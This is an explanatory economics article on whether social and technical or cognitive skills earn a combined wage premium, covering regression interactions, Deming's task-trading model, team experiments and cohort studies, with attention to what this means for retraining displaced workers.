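# Social and technical skills together: how the labour market rewards the combination, and what that means for retraining displaced workers

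## Skills, wage returns and what complementarity means

The return to a skill is the difference in pay associated with having more of it, other measured factors being equal. Economists estimate returns from surveys that record both what people can do and what they earn. Over the past decade or so, some have argued that technical and social ability pay best when one person has both. This bears on how to retrain displaced workers, who lost their jobs because their employer automated the work, moved it or closed. A displaced machine operator with funding for six months of training could learn a technical skill, such as programming newer machines, a social skill, such as negotiating with customers, or some of each. A training agency faces the same choice for thousands of people.

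Two American findings seem to favour splitting retraining time between social and technical skills. Deming (2017) reported in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that having both social and cognitive skills raises pay by more than the sum of their separate effects, as Catherine Weinberger had in 2014. He also reported that social skill has gained value since the 1980s. These are separate claims, and neither is about technical skill.

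### Kinds of skill and how studies measure them

*Skills and Earnings* (Woessmann, 2024), a review of this literature, defines skills as the capabilities workers need to perform productive tasks. People learn most of these skills, though some may be partly innate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a stricter definition in *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics*, counting only capacities that people develop over time through education, training or experience. The stricter definition suits a training agency better, because a high return to a trait that nobody can acquire does not justify a course.

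Social skill is the ability to work with, read, persuade and coordinate with other people. Cognitive skill is general reasoning ability as measured by a test. American studies often measure it with the Armed Forces Qualifying Test (AFQT), a test of reading comprehension, vocabulary, arithmetic and mathematics that the US military uses to screen recruits. Technical skill is learned, job-specific competence such as programming, accounting or machine maintenance. People who score well on cognitive tests tend to learn technical subjects faster, but a high AFQT score does not mean that someone can write a program or repair a pump. Woessmann makes roughly this distinction between "basic" skills, which mainly help people learn other things or use them well, and "applied" skills, which people use directly on the job. Cognitive and social skills are closer to basic, and technical skills are closer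 to applied.

"Noncognitive" is a less useful word because economists have used it for self-esteem, persistence, teamwork and much else. Woessmann objects that nearly all of these involve thinking. Autor (2026), in *Dimensions of skill*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, notes how much work there is on such skills and adds, "I still don't know what this means." Deming uses the word only for the average of two questionnaires, one on self-esteem and one on locus of control, which is whether people credit their own actions or outside forces for what happens to them. Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, a study of young Germans, separates social skills from "diligence", meaning careful and efficient work. Edin and colleagues interpret psychologists' interview ratings of Swedish conscripts as measures of teamwork and leadership. The interview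 also covered persistence and emotional stability, so a rising return to the rating could come from any of these traits.

The measures of social skill are just as mixed. Deming averaged four answers from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed a sample of Americans since they were 14 to 22: how outgoing respondents considered themselves as young adults, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school, and whether they played sports there. The score correlates only weakly with the AFQT, at about 0.26, so it is probably not a second test of reasoning. Weinberger combined mathematics scores with a record of who had played sports or held a leadership role in high school. Deming and Lisa Kahn searched job advertisements for words such as "teamwork" and "negotiation", which shows what employers want rather than what their workers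 can do.

These measures are distant proxies for the purpose of retraining. No course can change whether a worker played school sports, and an outgoing manner is only part of what makes someone good at settling a dispute. Deming argues that a poor proxy would probably understate the value of social skill. That may be right for the size of the return, but it doesn't help in deciding what to teach.

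Fewer studies measure technical skill. Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate separate cognitive, interpersonal and manual skills, and Baley and colleagues extract a technical dimension from the same 1979 survey. Deming and Kahn use keyword categories for software and finance. But the studies by Weinberger and Deming, which are usually cited as evidence of a wage premium for the combination, pair social skill with test scores rather than technical skill.

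### The wage regression

A wage regression fits an equation to the pay and characteristics of many workers. In its simplest form, the equation for this subject is:

ln(wage) = a + b1·Cog + b2·Soc + b3·Cog×Soc

ln(wage) is the natural logarithm of hourly pay, Cog and Soc are a worker's cognitive and social skill scores, and a is log pay when both scores are zero. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of spread. Because pay is in logarithms, the coefficients can be read roughly as percentages. If b2 is 0.06, for example, one standard deviation more social skill goes with about 6 percent more pay for a worker of average cognitive skill. In practice, researchers also control for things like age, region, race and gender.

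The last term multiplies the two scores, and its coefficient, b3, is the interaction coefficient. A worker's return to social skill is b2 + b3·Cog. If b2 is 0.06 and b3 is 0.02, social skill adds about 4 percent to pay for someone one standard deviation below the cognitive average, 6 percent at the average and 8 percent for someone one standard deviation above it. Complementarity means that each skill adds more to pay the more a worker has of the other.

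Three claims that newspapers and policy papers often merge come apart in this notation:

- Social skill pays: b2 is above zero.
- Social skill pays more than it used to: b2 is larger for recent workers than for earlier ones.
- Social skill pays more for people with high cognitive skill: b3 is above zero. The same claim about technical skill needs a regression with a technical measure in place of Cog.

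Any of these can hold without the others. If every worker's reward for social skill doubled, b2 would double and b3 could stay at zero. Growing complementarity means that b3 rises over time, which needs separate evidence. The two trends seem to have moved in opposite directions in Finland. Woessmann reports that Izadi and Tuhkuri found a rising return to extraversion between 2001 and 2015, along with signs that its complementarity with cognitive skill was falling.

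Comparisons over time can also mislead, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much people differ in the skill. If people came to differ twice as much in social skill while the skill's true effect on pay stayed the same, the coefficient per standard deviation would double. Woessmann points out that studies of trends mostly have to assume that the spread has not changed, because the surveys rarely measure social skill the same way twice.

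### Dollars and percentages

Whether two skills are complements can depend on whether wages are compared in dollars or in percentages. In a hypothetical labour market, a worker with neither skill earns $20 an hour, a worker with only the technical skill earns $26, a worker with only the social skill earns $22, and a worker with both earns $28.60. The technical skill alone adds $6 and the social skill alone adds $2, so adding the two gains to the base wage gives $28. The worker with both skills earns $0.60 more than that, so the skills are complements when measured in dollars.

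The two skills are not complements when returns are measured in percentages. Social skill raises pay by 10 percent both for workers without technical skill (from $20 to $22) and for workers with it (from $26 to $28.60), so a regression on log wages would give an interaction coefficient of zero. The table varies only the pay of the worker with both skills and keeps the other three wages fixed.

| Hourly pay with both skills | Dollars beyond the sum of the parts | What social skill adds to a technical worker's pay | Interaction coefficient in logs |
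|---|---|---|---|
| $28.00 | $0.00 | 7.7% | −0.021 |
| $28.60 | $0.60 | 10.0% | 0 |
| $29.50 | $1.50 | 13.5% | +0.031 |

The $0.60 in the middle row is the base wage times the two percentage gains (20 × 0.30 × 0.10). So any two skills that each raise pay by a fixed percentage will look like complements in dollars, even if they are unrelated on the job. A positive interaction in logs is harder to get, so it is better evidence that the combination itself matters.

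In Deming's theory, social skill makes it easier for colleagues to divide work among themselves. He concedes in a footnote that the model implies complementarity when wages are measured in dollars but none when they are measured in logs. He estimated both versions and found complementarity in both, more strongly in dollars. The log result therefore goes beyond what the theory predicts, and some other mechanism may be contributing to it.

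A worker choosing a course has rent to pay, so the gain in dollars matters. In the example, learning the social skill adds $2.60 an hour for someone who already has the technical skill and $2.00 for someone with neither. Over a 2,000-hour working year, that is $5,200 against $4,000. But someone with neither skill should still learn the technical one first if the two courses cost the same, because it adds $6 an hour rather than $2. Complementarity affects who gains most from a second skill, but it does not settle which skill to learn first, and a training agency would be wrong to read it as a general case for teaching social skills.

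### Tasks, routine work and O*NET

Economists distinguish skills, which belong to workers, from tasks, the pieces of work that make up a job. A task is routine if a person or machine can complete it by following explicit rules, which makes it easier to automate. Some routine tasks still require a great deal of cognitive skill, and Deming gives the example of complex mathematical calculation.

Most American research on tasks relies on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations. Deming calculates an occupation's social skill intensity by averaging four of its items:

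- coordination, or adjusting one's actions to those of other people
- negotiation, or bringing people together to reconcile their differences
- persuasion, or getting others to change their minds or behaviour
- social perceptiveness, or noticing how others react and understanding why

O*NET's *Soft Skills Custom List* also includes two social skills that Deming leaves out, teaching others and actively looking for ways to help them. O*NET's *Browse by Transferable Skills* lists eleven technical skills, including programming, repairing, installation and troubleshooting. Accounting is not on that list, so a study that uses O*NET's definition of "technical" covers fewer skills than the word ordinarily does.

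The ratings describe occupations, not the people in them, so a shy nurse and an outgoing nurse get the same score. O*NET's *Transferable Skills* file covers 910 occupations and scores each skill for its importance and for the level the work demands. In the examples in O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), eight analysts supplied each skill rating. If occupations that need both mathematics and social skill are growing, that is evidence about what employers want done, but it does not show what a particular worker earns by having both skills.

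Measures of routine work also vary. Deming averages two O*NET questions, on how automated a job is and how important it is to repeat the same activity. An older index used finger dexterity and how far a job requires meeting set limits and standards. Computer scientists rank as much more routine on Deming's measure than on the older one, and pharmacists as much less. His measure has a strong negative correlation with social skill intensity (−0.68), so it is hard to tell whether pay is responding to routine work or to social skills.

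### Why sorting makes returns hard to read as causes

Outgoing people tend to move into sales, teaching and management, partly because they do those jobs well and partly because they like them. Economists call this kind of selection into jobs sorting, and it complicates every estimate of the wage return to a skill.

A comparison of all workers counts any wage gain that social skill brings by helping people into better-paid occupations, while a comparison within one occupation leaves that gain out. Workers in the same occupation are also a selected group, since shy people who became sales managers probably had some other strength that got them there. Deming therefore advises caution with returns estimated within occupations. He also follows the same workers as they change occupations, which removes fixed differences between people. However, workers choose when and where to move, and the method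 works only if some friction in the labour market keeps them from sorting perfectly into occupations.

Workers' preferences can instead lower the wage return to social skills. Krueger and Schkade, whom Deming discusses, found that gregarious workers take jobs with more social contact and suggested that they do so because they enjoy it. Employers could then fill these jobs at lower pay, and the wage would understate how much the skill contributes to production.

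Woessmann adds two problems that would exist even without sorting. Well-paid jobs may themselves build skills, and well-connected parents may both raise confident children and find them good jobs. Surveys that measured skill before people started work largely avoid the first problem but not the second. Experiments with invented résumés provide stronger evidence of causation. Piopiunik and colleagues varied the résumés they showed to German personnel managers and found that social volunteering made the managers more likely to invite school leavers to interview. This is good evidence that employers respond to a sign of social skill, but it does not show that they pay more for it.

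Sorting limits how well these estimates apply to retraining. The workers in the data mostly chose social jobs because the jobs suited them. A displaced machinist who takes a customer service course because the agency offers nothing else may earn a smaller return, and a wage regression cannot measure how much smaller.

### Direct and total returns

Skills also affect pay through schooling. A capable, sociable seventeen-year-old is more likely to finish university, and graduates earn more. Navarini distinguishes a skill's direct return, which is its effect on pay with later educational choices held fixed, from its total return, which includes its effect through those choices. In a hypothetical example, a skill raises pay by 5 percent among people with the same schooling and raises the chance of a degree by 10 percentage points, and a degree raises pay by 40 percent. The direct return is then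 5 percent and the total return is about 9 percent.

Controlling for years of education removes the part of the wage return to skill that works through schooling, which can be large. Woessmann reports that across 32 countries in an international survey of adult skills, one standard deviation more numeracy went with 20 percent higher earnings, and controlling for years of schooling cut that estimate by 43 percent. Navarini's preliminary German regressions relate skills at age 17 to pay in the first job. For the older of his two cohorts, born between 1987 and 1995, the cognitive coefficient falls from 0.080 with controls for family background to 0.030 when educational choices are added. The social coefficient falls from 0.014 to almost nothing, but even the initial estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of those educational choices came before age 17, so the falls in these coefficients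 don't only reflect skill affecting pay through schooling.

Economists disagree about whether to control for education when estimating the wage return to skills. Woessmann calls education a "bad control" because skills come partly from education. Deming reports results with and without it, including it to guard against differences in ability that the AFQT misses. Both have a point, and they are partly estimating different things. Navarini argues that controlling for education doesn't cleanly isolate the direct return to skills either. Two people with the same degree but different test scores probably differ in something the test did not capture, such as stamina or support at home, and the comparison mixes the effect of that difference with the effect of skill.

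A school deciding what to teach fifteen-year-olds should care about the total return, including the part that comes through university, because its students may still go. A displaced worker of fifty who will not be taking a degree can gain little of that part, so the direct return is the better guide.

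## Why working with others can raise the value of technical ability

A wage regression can show that two skills pay better together but not why, and a training agency needs some idea of the reason. Workers may keep a premium that comes from better teamwork when they change jobs, but a premium that comes from promotion into management does not help people who never become managers. Deming's explanation, the most fully developed, treats colleagues like countries that trade with each other. It concerns cognitive skill, so applying it to technical skill takes an extra step.

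### Workers who trade tasks

The economist David Ricardo argued two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Each concentrates on the goods where it compares best with the other and buys the rest. Deming replaces the countries with two workers and the goods with tasks. A job is a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and the finished product needs all of them. A worker can do every task herself, or she can do more of what she is relatively good at and swap the results with a colleague. Three quantities determine how much they swap:

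- A is a worker's cognitive skill, which the model treats as average productivity. A worker with 10 percent more of it is 10 percent more productive at every task.
- S is a worker's social skill, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two workers' scores gives S*, the share of a task's value that survives a trade between them.
- θ (theta) is the spread of productivity across tasks. When it is zero, the abler worker is better at everything by the same ratio, and the two have no reason to trade.

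The lost share, 1 − S*, is the coordination cost. Deming suggests thinking of S as the probability that a worker correctly tells a colleague what she is and isn't good at. He treats communication purely as friction, so if two people produce the same amount, the one who spends longer in meetings has less social skill. A clever worker with a low S does too many tasks herself.

The model lines up the tasks so that worker 1's relative advantage falls steadily from one end to the other:

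γ(i) = Ā·exp(θ(1 − 2i))

Here γ(i) is worker 1's productivity at task i divided by worker 2's, and Ā is the ratio of their cognitive skills. If their cognitive skills are equal and θ is 1, worker 1 is about 2.7 times as productive as worker 2 at task 0, they are equally productive at the midpoint, and the reverse is true at task 1. If θ is 2, the better worker at each end is about 7.4 times as productive as the other.

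### A worked example

Suppose that the two workers are equally able and S* is 2/3, so a third of the value disappears whenever they trade. Worker 1 should then hand over a task only if her colleague is at least 1.5 times as good at it. With θ at 1, he reaches that ratio at about task 0.70. She hands over everything above that point, he hands over everything below 0.30, and each of them does the tasks in between for themselves. In general, the upper threshold is

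iH = ½ − ln(S*)/(2θ)

and the untraded share of tasks is −ln(S*)/θ, which comes to 41 percent here. If θ is 2, the colleague's advantage grows faster along the range, so he reaches the 1.5 ratio sooner and only 20 percent of tasks go untraded.

Working together multiplies each worker's output by exp(θ(1 − iH)²). Pay equals the value of output in this model, so pay rises by the same factor. The last two columns of the table compare a pair of workers who would each make $20 an hour alone with a pair who would each make $40.

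| θ | Untraded tasks | Gain over working alone | Extra hourly pay, $20 pair | Extra hourly pay, $40 pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 9.2% | $1.85 | $3.70 |
| 2 | 20% | 37.4% | $7.48 | $14.97 |

If no value were lost in trading, the gains would be 28 percent and 65 percent. Losing a third of the value of each trade removes about two-thirds of the possible gain when θ is 1. Most of this loss comes from the trades that still happen, and the rest comes from trades that are no longer worth making. If S* fell below about 0.37, the two would stop trading and work alone.

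Because S* is a product, a worker's pay depends on her colleague's social skill as much as on her own. In the example with θ at 1, if both workers start with a score of about 0.82 and a course raises one worker's score to 0.90, both workers' pay rises by about 3 percent. A worker who paid for the course herself would get half of the benefit. This spillover also makes the wage return hard to estimate, as Deming acknowledges, because surveys rarely record the skills of a respondent's colleagues.

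### Why the premium appears in dollars but not in percentages

Teamwork adds twice as many dollars for the $40 pair as for the $20 pair because the abler workers have more valuable output to trade. The percentage gain is the same for both. For equally able workers, the logarithm of pay is

ln(pay) = ln(A) + θ(1 − iH)² + a constant

and iH depends only on S* and θ. Cognitive skill and social skill sit in separate terms, so neither changes the percentage return to the other, and the interaction coefficient in a log wage regression should be zero. Autor's slides state the complementarity in logs, but that does not follow from these equations when the workers are equally able.

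Even in dollars, the advantage to abler workers depends on their colleagues. If a worker who would make $30 alone is paired with someone who would make $20, with S* at 2/3 and θ at 1, she gains 6.5 percent, or $1.95, while her partner gains 12.5 percent, or $2.50. With a partner as able as herself, she would gain $2.77. Her $1.95 is barely more than the $1.85 that two $20 workers would each gain together. The model's case for combining the two skills is therefore much stronger for people who work among able colleagues.

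In the model, technical training is closer to a rise in θ than to a rise in A. A course in programming milling machines, for example, makes a machinist much better at a few tasks and no better at the rest. Social skill and θ do reinforce each other in percentage terms. A 10 percent rise in S* adds about 3 percent to pay when θ is 1 and about 4 percent when θ is 2. So the theory may give more reason to expect a premium in log pay for combining social skill with specialised technical skill than with the cognitive skill that Deming measured, though he does not make this argument. The premium also depends on what the machinist learns, because if she takes up something her colleagues already do well, she becomes more like them and has less to trade.

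### Why computers might raise the return to social skill

Most trained people do a routine task about equally well, and computers take over routine tasks first. The remaining work has no single best method, and Deming argues that people's productivity varies more from task to task in such work. On this view, computerisation increases this variation (θ), which gives workers more to gain from trading tasks with each other and makes social skill more valuable in every occupation.

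This argument supports a rising return to social skill, but it implies growing complementarity with technical skill only when wages are measured in dollars. In log wages, a higher θ raises the coefficient on social skill and leaves the interaction at zero, so a finding that the log interaction grew over time would need another explanation.

Deming has no direct measure of θ, so his regressions use ratings of how routine an occupation is. He also cites case studies of workplaces, including banks and machine shops, where firms introduced computers and moved skilled staff into flexible teams with more job rotation and multitasking. These studies support the idea that work became more varied. However, job rotation doesn't quite fit the model, because a higher θ should lead each worker to do fewer kinds of task, not more.

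*Superstar Teams* (Freund, 2024) provides better evidence of deepening specialisation. It models firms that assign tasks to workers whose abilities are uneven. A talented worker with weak colleagues has to spend time on tasks she does relatively badly, and she loses more output this way than a less talented worker would. Talented workers therefore gain more from having talented colleagues, and this difference grows as specialisation deepens. Using German records of workers and their employers, Freund estimates that this complementarity more than doubled between 1985–1992 and 2010–2017, while surveys recorded a shift towards more complex tasks. The result supports the part of Deming's theory about θ, but it concerns only the talent of workers and their colleagues, not their social skills.

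### Other explanations for a premium

Weinberger (2010), in *The Increasing Complementarity between Cognitive and Social Skills*, an early draft of her 2014 study, starts with workers who have mathematical skill, social skill or both. If a job uses only one skill at a time, a person with both earns no more than they would with only the better-paid skill. If the job uses both at once, that person produces more. An employer could instead pair a mathematician with a good communicator, but Weinberger points out that communication costs are lower when one person has both skills.

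Weinberger and Deming both assume that communication takes effort. Deming argues that social skill lets a specialist rely on other people, while Weinberger argues that a worker with both skills is valuable because the firm doesn't need a second person. If communication became easier, as it might with generative AI, two specialists could more easily replace the worker with both skills, and the premium in Weinberger's account would shrink. In Deming's equations, a tool that raised S* by the same proportion for everyone would instead increase trade and make each worker's own social skill more valuable.

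Weinberger's definition of increasing complementarity is also looser than one based on an interaction coefficient. She requires the premium for having both skills to grow faster than the premium for either one, which can happen simply because both separate premiums rise. Suppose that mathematical skill adds $6 an hour, social skill adds $2 and both together add $8. If the separate premiums rise to $7 and $3 and the joint one to $10, the joint premium has grown by $2 and the others by $1 each. That meets her definition in dollars, but the joint premium is still exactly the sum of the separate ones.

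A positive interaction can also appear when no job rewards the combination. In Roy models, workers have several skills, each occupation pays differently for each skill, and people end up where their mix pays best. Deming notes that these models usually treat the skills' effects on pay as separate and additive. Suppose that warehouses pay nothing extra for social skill, hospitals pay 8 percent more for each standard deviation of it, and hospitals hire only people with high test scores. Each standard deviation of social skill then raises pay by 8 percent for high scorers and not at all for low scorers. A regression on all workers would show this as complementarity, even though reasoning ability doesn't make social skill more useful in either workplace. A displaced warehouse worker in this example would gain no extra pay from a communication course unless a hospital hired her.

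Promotion could work similarly. Firms may pick managers from among their technically able staff and favour the more sociable ones, in which case the premium for both skills would partly be a manager's salary. *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned managers to teams. According to Autor, the experiment had 555 participants in groups of three, and each manager led four groups. He reports that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a group's score by 0.22 standard deviations, after accounting for how good everyone was at the task.

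The better managers scored higher on reasoning and on economic decision-making, a test that partly measures whether people understand comparative advantage. They were no better than others at reading emotions, as measured by the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose the word that best describes the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes. More extraverted participants were keener to be in charge, but among managers selected because they most wanted the role, the extraverts did worse. If firms also promote people who put themselves forward, outgoing and able workers could earn more without being better managers. However, the experiment used short puzzles, and its managers faced few of the conflicts and personnel problems that real managers regularly handle.

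Employers may also need time to find out who has social skill. They can check a degree or certificate when hiring, but they learn how a person treats colleagues only by watching. Deming leaves room for explanations based on how employers acquire information, and Philippe Aghion and co-authors have applied this one to less educated workers. If it is right, the return to social skill grows with time at a firm, and displacement is especially costly for people who are good with others, because a new employer has not yet seen them work. A training agency might then help them as much by arranging a credible reference or a trial placement as by offering a course. Deming also mentions the possibility that employers simply like sociable people and pay them more than their work justifies.

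### Randomly assembled teams

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested whether some people make their teams perform better than the members' individual abilities would predict. Participants first worked alone on three kinds of problem: memorising words, pictures and stories, completing visual patterns, and finding the highest value of an unknown function by guessing. They then visited a laboratory twice, each time working on similar problems in two different, randomly assembled groups of three. The final sample was 255 people in 343 groups.

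The researchers predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores and measured how far the group scored above or below the prediction. A single good result could come from luck or an unusually good mix of people, but when someone's groups repeatedly score higher than predicted with different partners, that person is probably the cause.

Weidmann and Deming found that some people improve their group's performance by being good team players. Someone one standard deviation better as a team player raised group performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 percent of the effect of individual skill at the task. In their main test, an effect this large would arise by chance less than 3 percent of the time. On a separate code-breaking task, which 85 groups completed, a group's average team player score did not significantly predict its performance, but a measure combining that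 score with the eyes test predicted it about as well as IQ did.

Better team players scored somewhat higher on the eyes test (a correlation of 0.16) but not on IQ, and they were no more extraverted. Deming's social skill score for the 1979 survey, however, relies heavily on how outgoing people say they are, so the trait associated with higher pay in that survey may not be the one that helped these groups.

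The memory problem tested task trading directly. Each group had 40 seconds to memorise words, pictures and stories, and could give each kind of material to the member who had done best with it when working alone. Groups with more social skill were no better at dividing the work this way. Weidmann and Deming also found no complementarity between cognitive and social skill in team performance. They caution that the test was weak, because the tasks were simple and even the best division of work helped only a little. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the most direct experiment so far still gives it no positive support.

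The evidence suggested instead that socially skilled people may get their colleagues to try harder. Groups that included a strong team player rushed the pattern problems 5 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for other groups. On the memory problem, people remembered more when their teammates had scored well on the eyes test, even though the teammates were looking at different material and could not help them. If socially skilled people do increase their colleagues' effort, much of what they add shows up in other people's work, and an employer who judges staff individually may never reward them for it.

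In the experiment with managers, groups scored half a standard deviation higher when the manager found the best initial assignment of tasks, according to Autor. But the skills that predicted good management were reasoning and economic decision-making. The gains from specialisation in Deming's model may be real, but a manager who is good at assigning tasks might capture them without anyone needing much social skill.

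Weidmann and Deming did not study wages, and everyone who finished received $100 regardless of how well their groups did. People who raise their team's output may not earn more for it, because employers may be unable to identify them. The researchers needed individual tests and repeated random regrouping to do so, and few employers have comparable information.

### Swedish workplaces

Neffke (2019), in *The value of complementary co-workers*, uses wage data and a measure closer to technical skill than a reasoning test. The data come from Swedish registers for 2001 to 2010, which record what people studied, where they worked and what they earned. Neffke sorted workers into 491 educational tracks, such as a college degree in accounting. Two tracks have high synergy if the same workplaces tend to employ both. They are close substitutes if they lead to the same occupations. Doctors and medical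 secretaries, for example, work together but cannot replace each other. Neffke defines complementarity as the part of a worker's synergy with colleagues that substitutability does not explain.

He then compared the earnings of men aged 20 to 60 in private firms, controlling for age, level of education and workplace size. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of synergy with colleagues was associated with 18.1 percent higher pay, and the same move in substitutability with 4.8 percent lower pay. So specialists earn more among colleagues whose knowledge complements theirs, as a theory of task trading predicts.

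The size of the gain depends on education. The increase in synergy was associated with 47.7 percent higher pay for college graduates but only 5.8 percent for men with upper secondary qualifications. Neffke suggests that graduates are harder to replace and can bargain for a larger share of what the team produces. This is discouraging for many displaced workers. However, carpenters, painters and masons also tend to work in highly complementary teams, so the pattern extends beyond offices and hospitals.

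Workers choose their jobs, so these estimates could partly reflect able people finding good workplaces. The direction of the results held when Neffke followed the same men as their colleagues changed, and a method designed to isolate cause and effect gave larger estimates. Neither check is as convincing as random assignment. The registers also record annual earnings rather than hourly pay, and they miss anything people learned on the job.

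The results suggest that a retraining agency should consider who a worker's future colleagues will be before it pays for a technical course. The course may be worth little if half the local workforce already holds the qualification, but it could pay well near employers who need the skill and lack it. Neffke also found that workers' complementarity with their colleagues rises for about 20 years after they leave education, partly because they move to jobs that suit them better. Someone who loses a job in mid-career may therefore lose a match that took years to find and that a certificate alone won't restore.

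Neffke shows that specialists earn more with the right colleagues, but the registers he used contain no measure of social skill, so he cannot show whether specialists who communicate well gain more than those who don't. Weidmann and Deming measured social skill but not pay. Neither study can therefore show that having both technical and social skill raises pay by more than the sum of what each adds on its own, or that any such premium has grown.

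## What American cohort studies found

Weinberger and Deming each used surveys that recorded social skill and pay to follow young Americans into work, and compared an older cohort with a younger one. Both found that people with more social skill earned more, and that this return was higher in the younger cohort. Their evidence on the combination of cognitive and social skill is weaker. Deming found a small premium for having both in one cohort, but only Weinberger found that the premium grew, and her estimates are imprecise.

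### High school seniors of 1972 and 1992

Weinberger compared two nationally representative groups of students in their last year of high school, in 1972 and 1992. She looked at the weekly pay of white men who were working full-time seven years later, 4,421 of them in 1979 and 3,024 in 1999. She left out women and other racial groups because their opportunities at school and work had changed so much in between. She measured skills by each man's rank on a mathematics test and whether he had played sports or led a school activity.

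The comparison only works if the activities attracted a similar share of students in both years. Otherwise a higher premium might only mean that a more select group was taking part. About 57 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second had played sports, and 16 percent of each had led a club, a performing arts group or a student publication. The share who had been team captains rose from 14 to 24 percent, so in her main regressions she counted playing a sport and ignored who was captain. Kuhn and Weinberger (2002) had been less careful about this in *Leadership Skills and Wages*. They reported a leadership premium of 4 percent in 1971 and 24 percent in 1992, but used a broad definition of leadership for the first figure and a narrow one for the second.

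The change is smaller when the definitions match. Men who had held any leadership role earned about 5 percent more than their classmates in 1979 and about 10 percent more in 1999. This rise of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3, which is how far chance typically moves the estimate. Economists usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. The premium for playing sports rose by a similar amount.

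The premium for mathematics grew too. The pay gap between the top and bottom of the test ranking rose from about 9 percent in 1979 to about 19 percent in 1999. Murnane, Willett and Levy (1995), in *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination*, had already found that basic cognitive skills affected the pay of 24-year-olds more in 1986 than in 1978. Weinberger also found that the increase went mostly to men who had played sports or led an activity. Their mathematics premium grew by about 15 percentage points over the two decades, while the premium for other men grew by about 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

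This contrast is the basis for her claim that demand for cognitive skill grew only for people who also had social skill. However, if the estimates for the two groups are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about as large as the gap itself. The data show that the mathematics premium grew for the sociable group, but not that it grew more for them than for everyone else.

Weinberger divided each cohort into four groups by whether a man scored above the median in mathematics and whether he had played sports or led an activity. Men with neither advantage earned on average $645.30 a week in 1979 and $629.31 in 1999, after adjusting for inflation. The table shows how much more the other groups earned.

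| Extra weekly pay compared with men who had neither | 1979 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Sports or leadership only | $42.88 | $73.15 |
| High mathematics score only | $47.57 | $56.10 |
| Both | $63.39 | $127.37 |
| Both, minus the sum of the two separate premiums | −$27.06 | −$1.88 |

The premium for having both skills doubled and grew much faster than either separate premium, so the figures meet Weinberger's definition of increasing complementarity. But the last row, which corresponds to the interaction coefficient, is negative in 1979 and close to zero in 1999. This means the premium for having both skills was smaller than the sum of the separate premiums in 1979 and about equal to it in 1999. The $25 increase in the last row has a standard error of about $43, so it could easily be chance.

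Weinberger suggests that men with neither skill may have lost ground because of falling minimum wages and weaker unions, which have little to do with skill. If their pay had held steady, the 1999 figure in the last row would be about +$14. That would help her case, but the figure could still easily be due to chance.

Weinberger said in *Smart and Socially Adept*, a UC Santa Barbara news article about the study, that in 1980 there was "no additional benefit to having both skills" and that now there is. That is roughly right if it means that a man with both skills now earns clearly more than a man with one. But a reader could easily take it to mean that having both raises earnings by more than the separate gains from each skill added together, which her averages do not show.

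### The rising college premium

Students who do well in mathematics are more likely to finish college, and the pay advantage of college graduates grew by about 17 percentage points between Weinberger's two cohorts. When she allows for that growth, the rise in the mathematics premium disappears. Among men with sports or leadership experience, the rise falls from 15 points to about 1. The rise in the premium for sports and leadership also shrinks, from about 6 points to less than 4, and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

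Weinberger argues that a degree may stand in for qualities that graduates already had as teenagers, so a rising college premium could partly be a rising premium for being both clever and sociable. The simplest explanation is that employers came to pay more for degrees, and that neither mathematics nor social skill gained much value separately. To test her explanation, she let the college premium grow at different rates for men with and without sports or leadership experience. It grew by about 20 points among men with that experience and by about 9 points among the rest.

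Weinberger also considered whether the kind of person who went to college had changed. The share of male sports players who graduated within seven years rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the share of other men rose only from 18 to 22 percent. If the additional athletes gained unusually large benefits from college, the premium among sociable graduates would have risen even if employers wanted the same skills as before. When she recalculated the trend assuming that these athletes gained twice as much as other graduates, the 20-point rise fell only to 19 points. Graduates' average rank in mathematics also stayed at about the 68th percentile.

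This is a good answer to the worry about who went to college, but it changes the claim, which is now about combining social skills with a degree instead of a high test score. A degree reflects persistence, family money and knowledge of a subject as well as reasoning ability. The difference between 20 and 9 points is less than twice its standard error. Among men without a degree, the premium for sports and leadership hardly changed over the two decades, which matters for displaced workers who never went to college.

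The estimates above come from Weinberger's 2010 draft, and the tables in the article she published in 2014 may differ. In the article's abstract, she still draws the strong conclusion that growing demand for cognitive skill affected only people with both skills. She also reports the same pattern when she groups workers by what their occupations require, though this is evidence more about jobs than about the people in them.

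### The 1979 cohort in detail

Deming's broader sample of about 11,000 people includes women, all racial groups and people who never finished high school. His data run until 2012, when the oldest respondents were in their mid-fifties. Before he accounts for AFQT scores, one standard deviation more social skill goes with 10.7 percent higher hourly pay. The figure drops to 5.5 percent once he includes the scores, so about half of the apparent return arises because sociable people also tend to do better on the test.

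He then adds the interaction between the two skills. The first row below is his main specification, and each later row adds another control. The last three columns show how much pay rises with one standard deviation more social skill, for workers whose cognitive skill is one standard deviation below average, average, and one standard deviation above average.

| Controls | Cognitive | Social | Interaction | Low scorer | Average | High scorer |
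|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.206 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Plus noncognitive score | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 2.4% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Plus years of education | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The main estimate of the interaction is more than three times its standard error of 0.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The interaction is small, however, compared with the separate returns to the two skills. For someone one standard deviation above average in both, the interaction adds 0.019 to log pay and the separate returns add 0.255, about 93 percent of the combined gain.

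When Deming controls for education, the interaction falls to 0.011 and is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most economists accept. Social and technical skills may therefore complement each other only very slightly for displaced workers who have finished their schooling.

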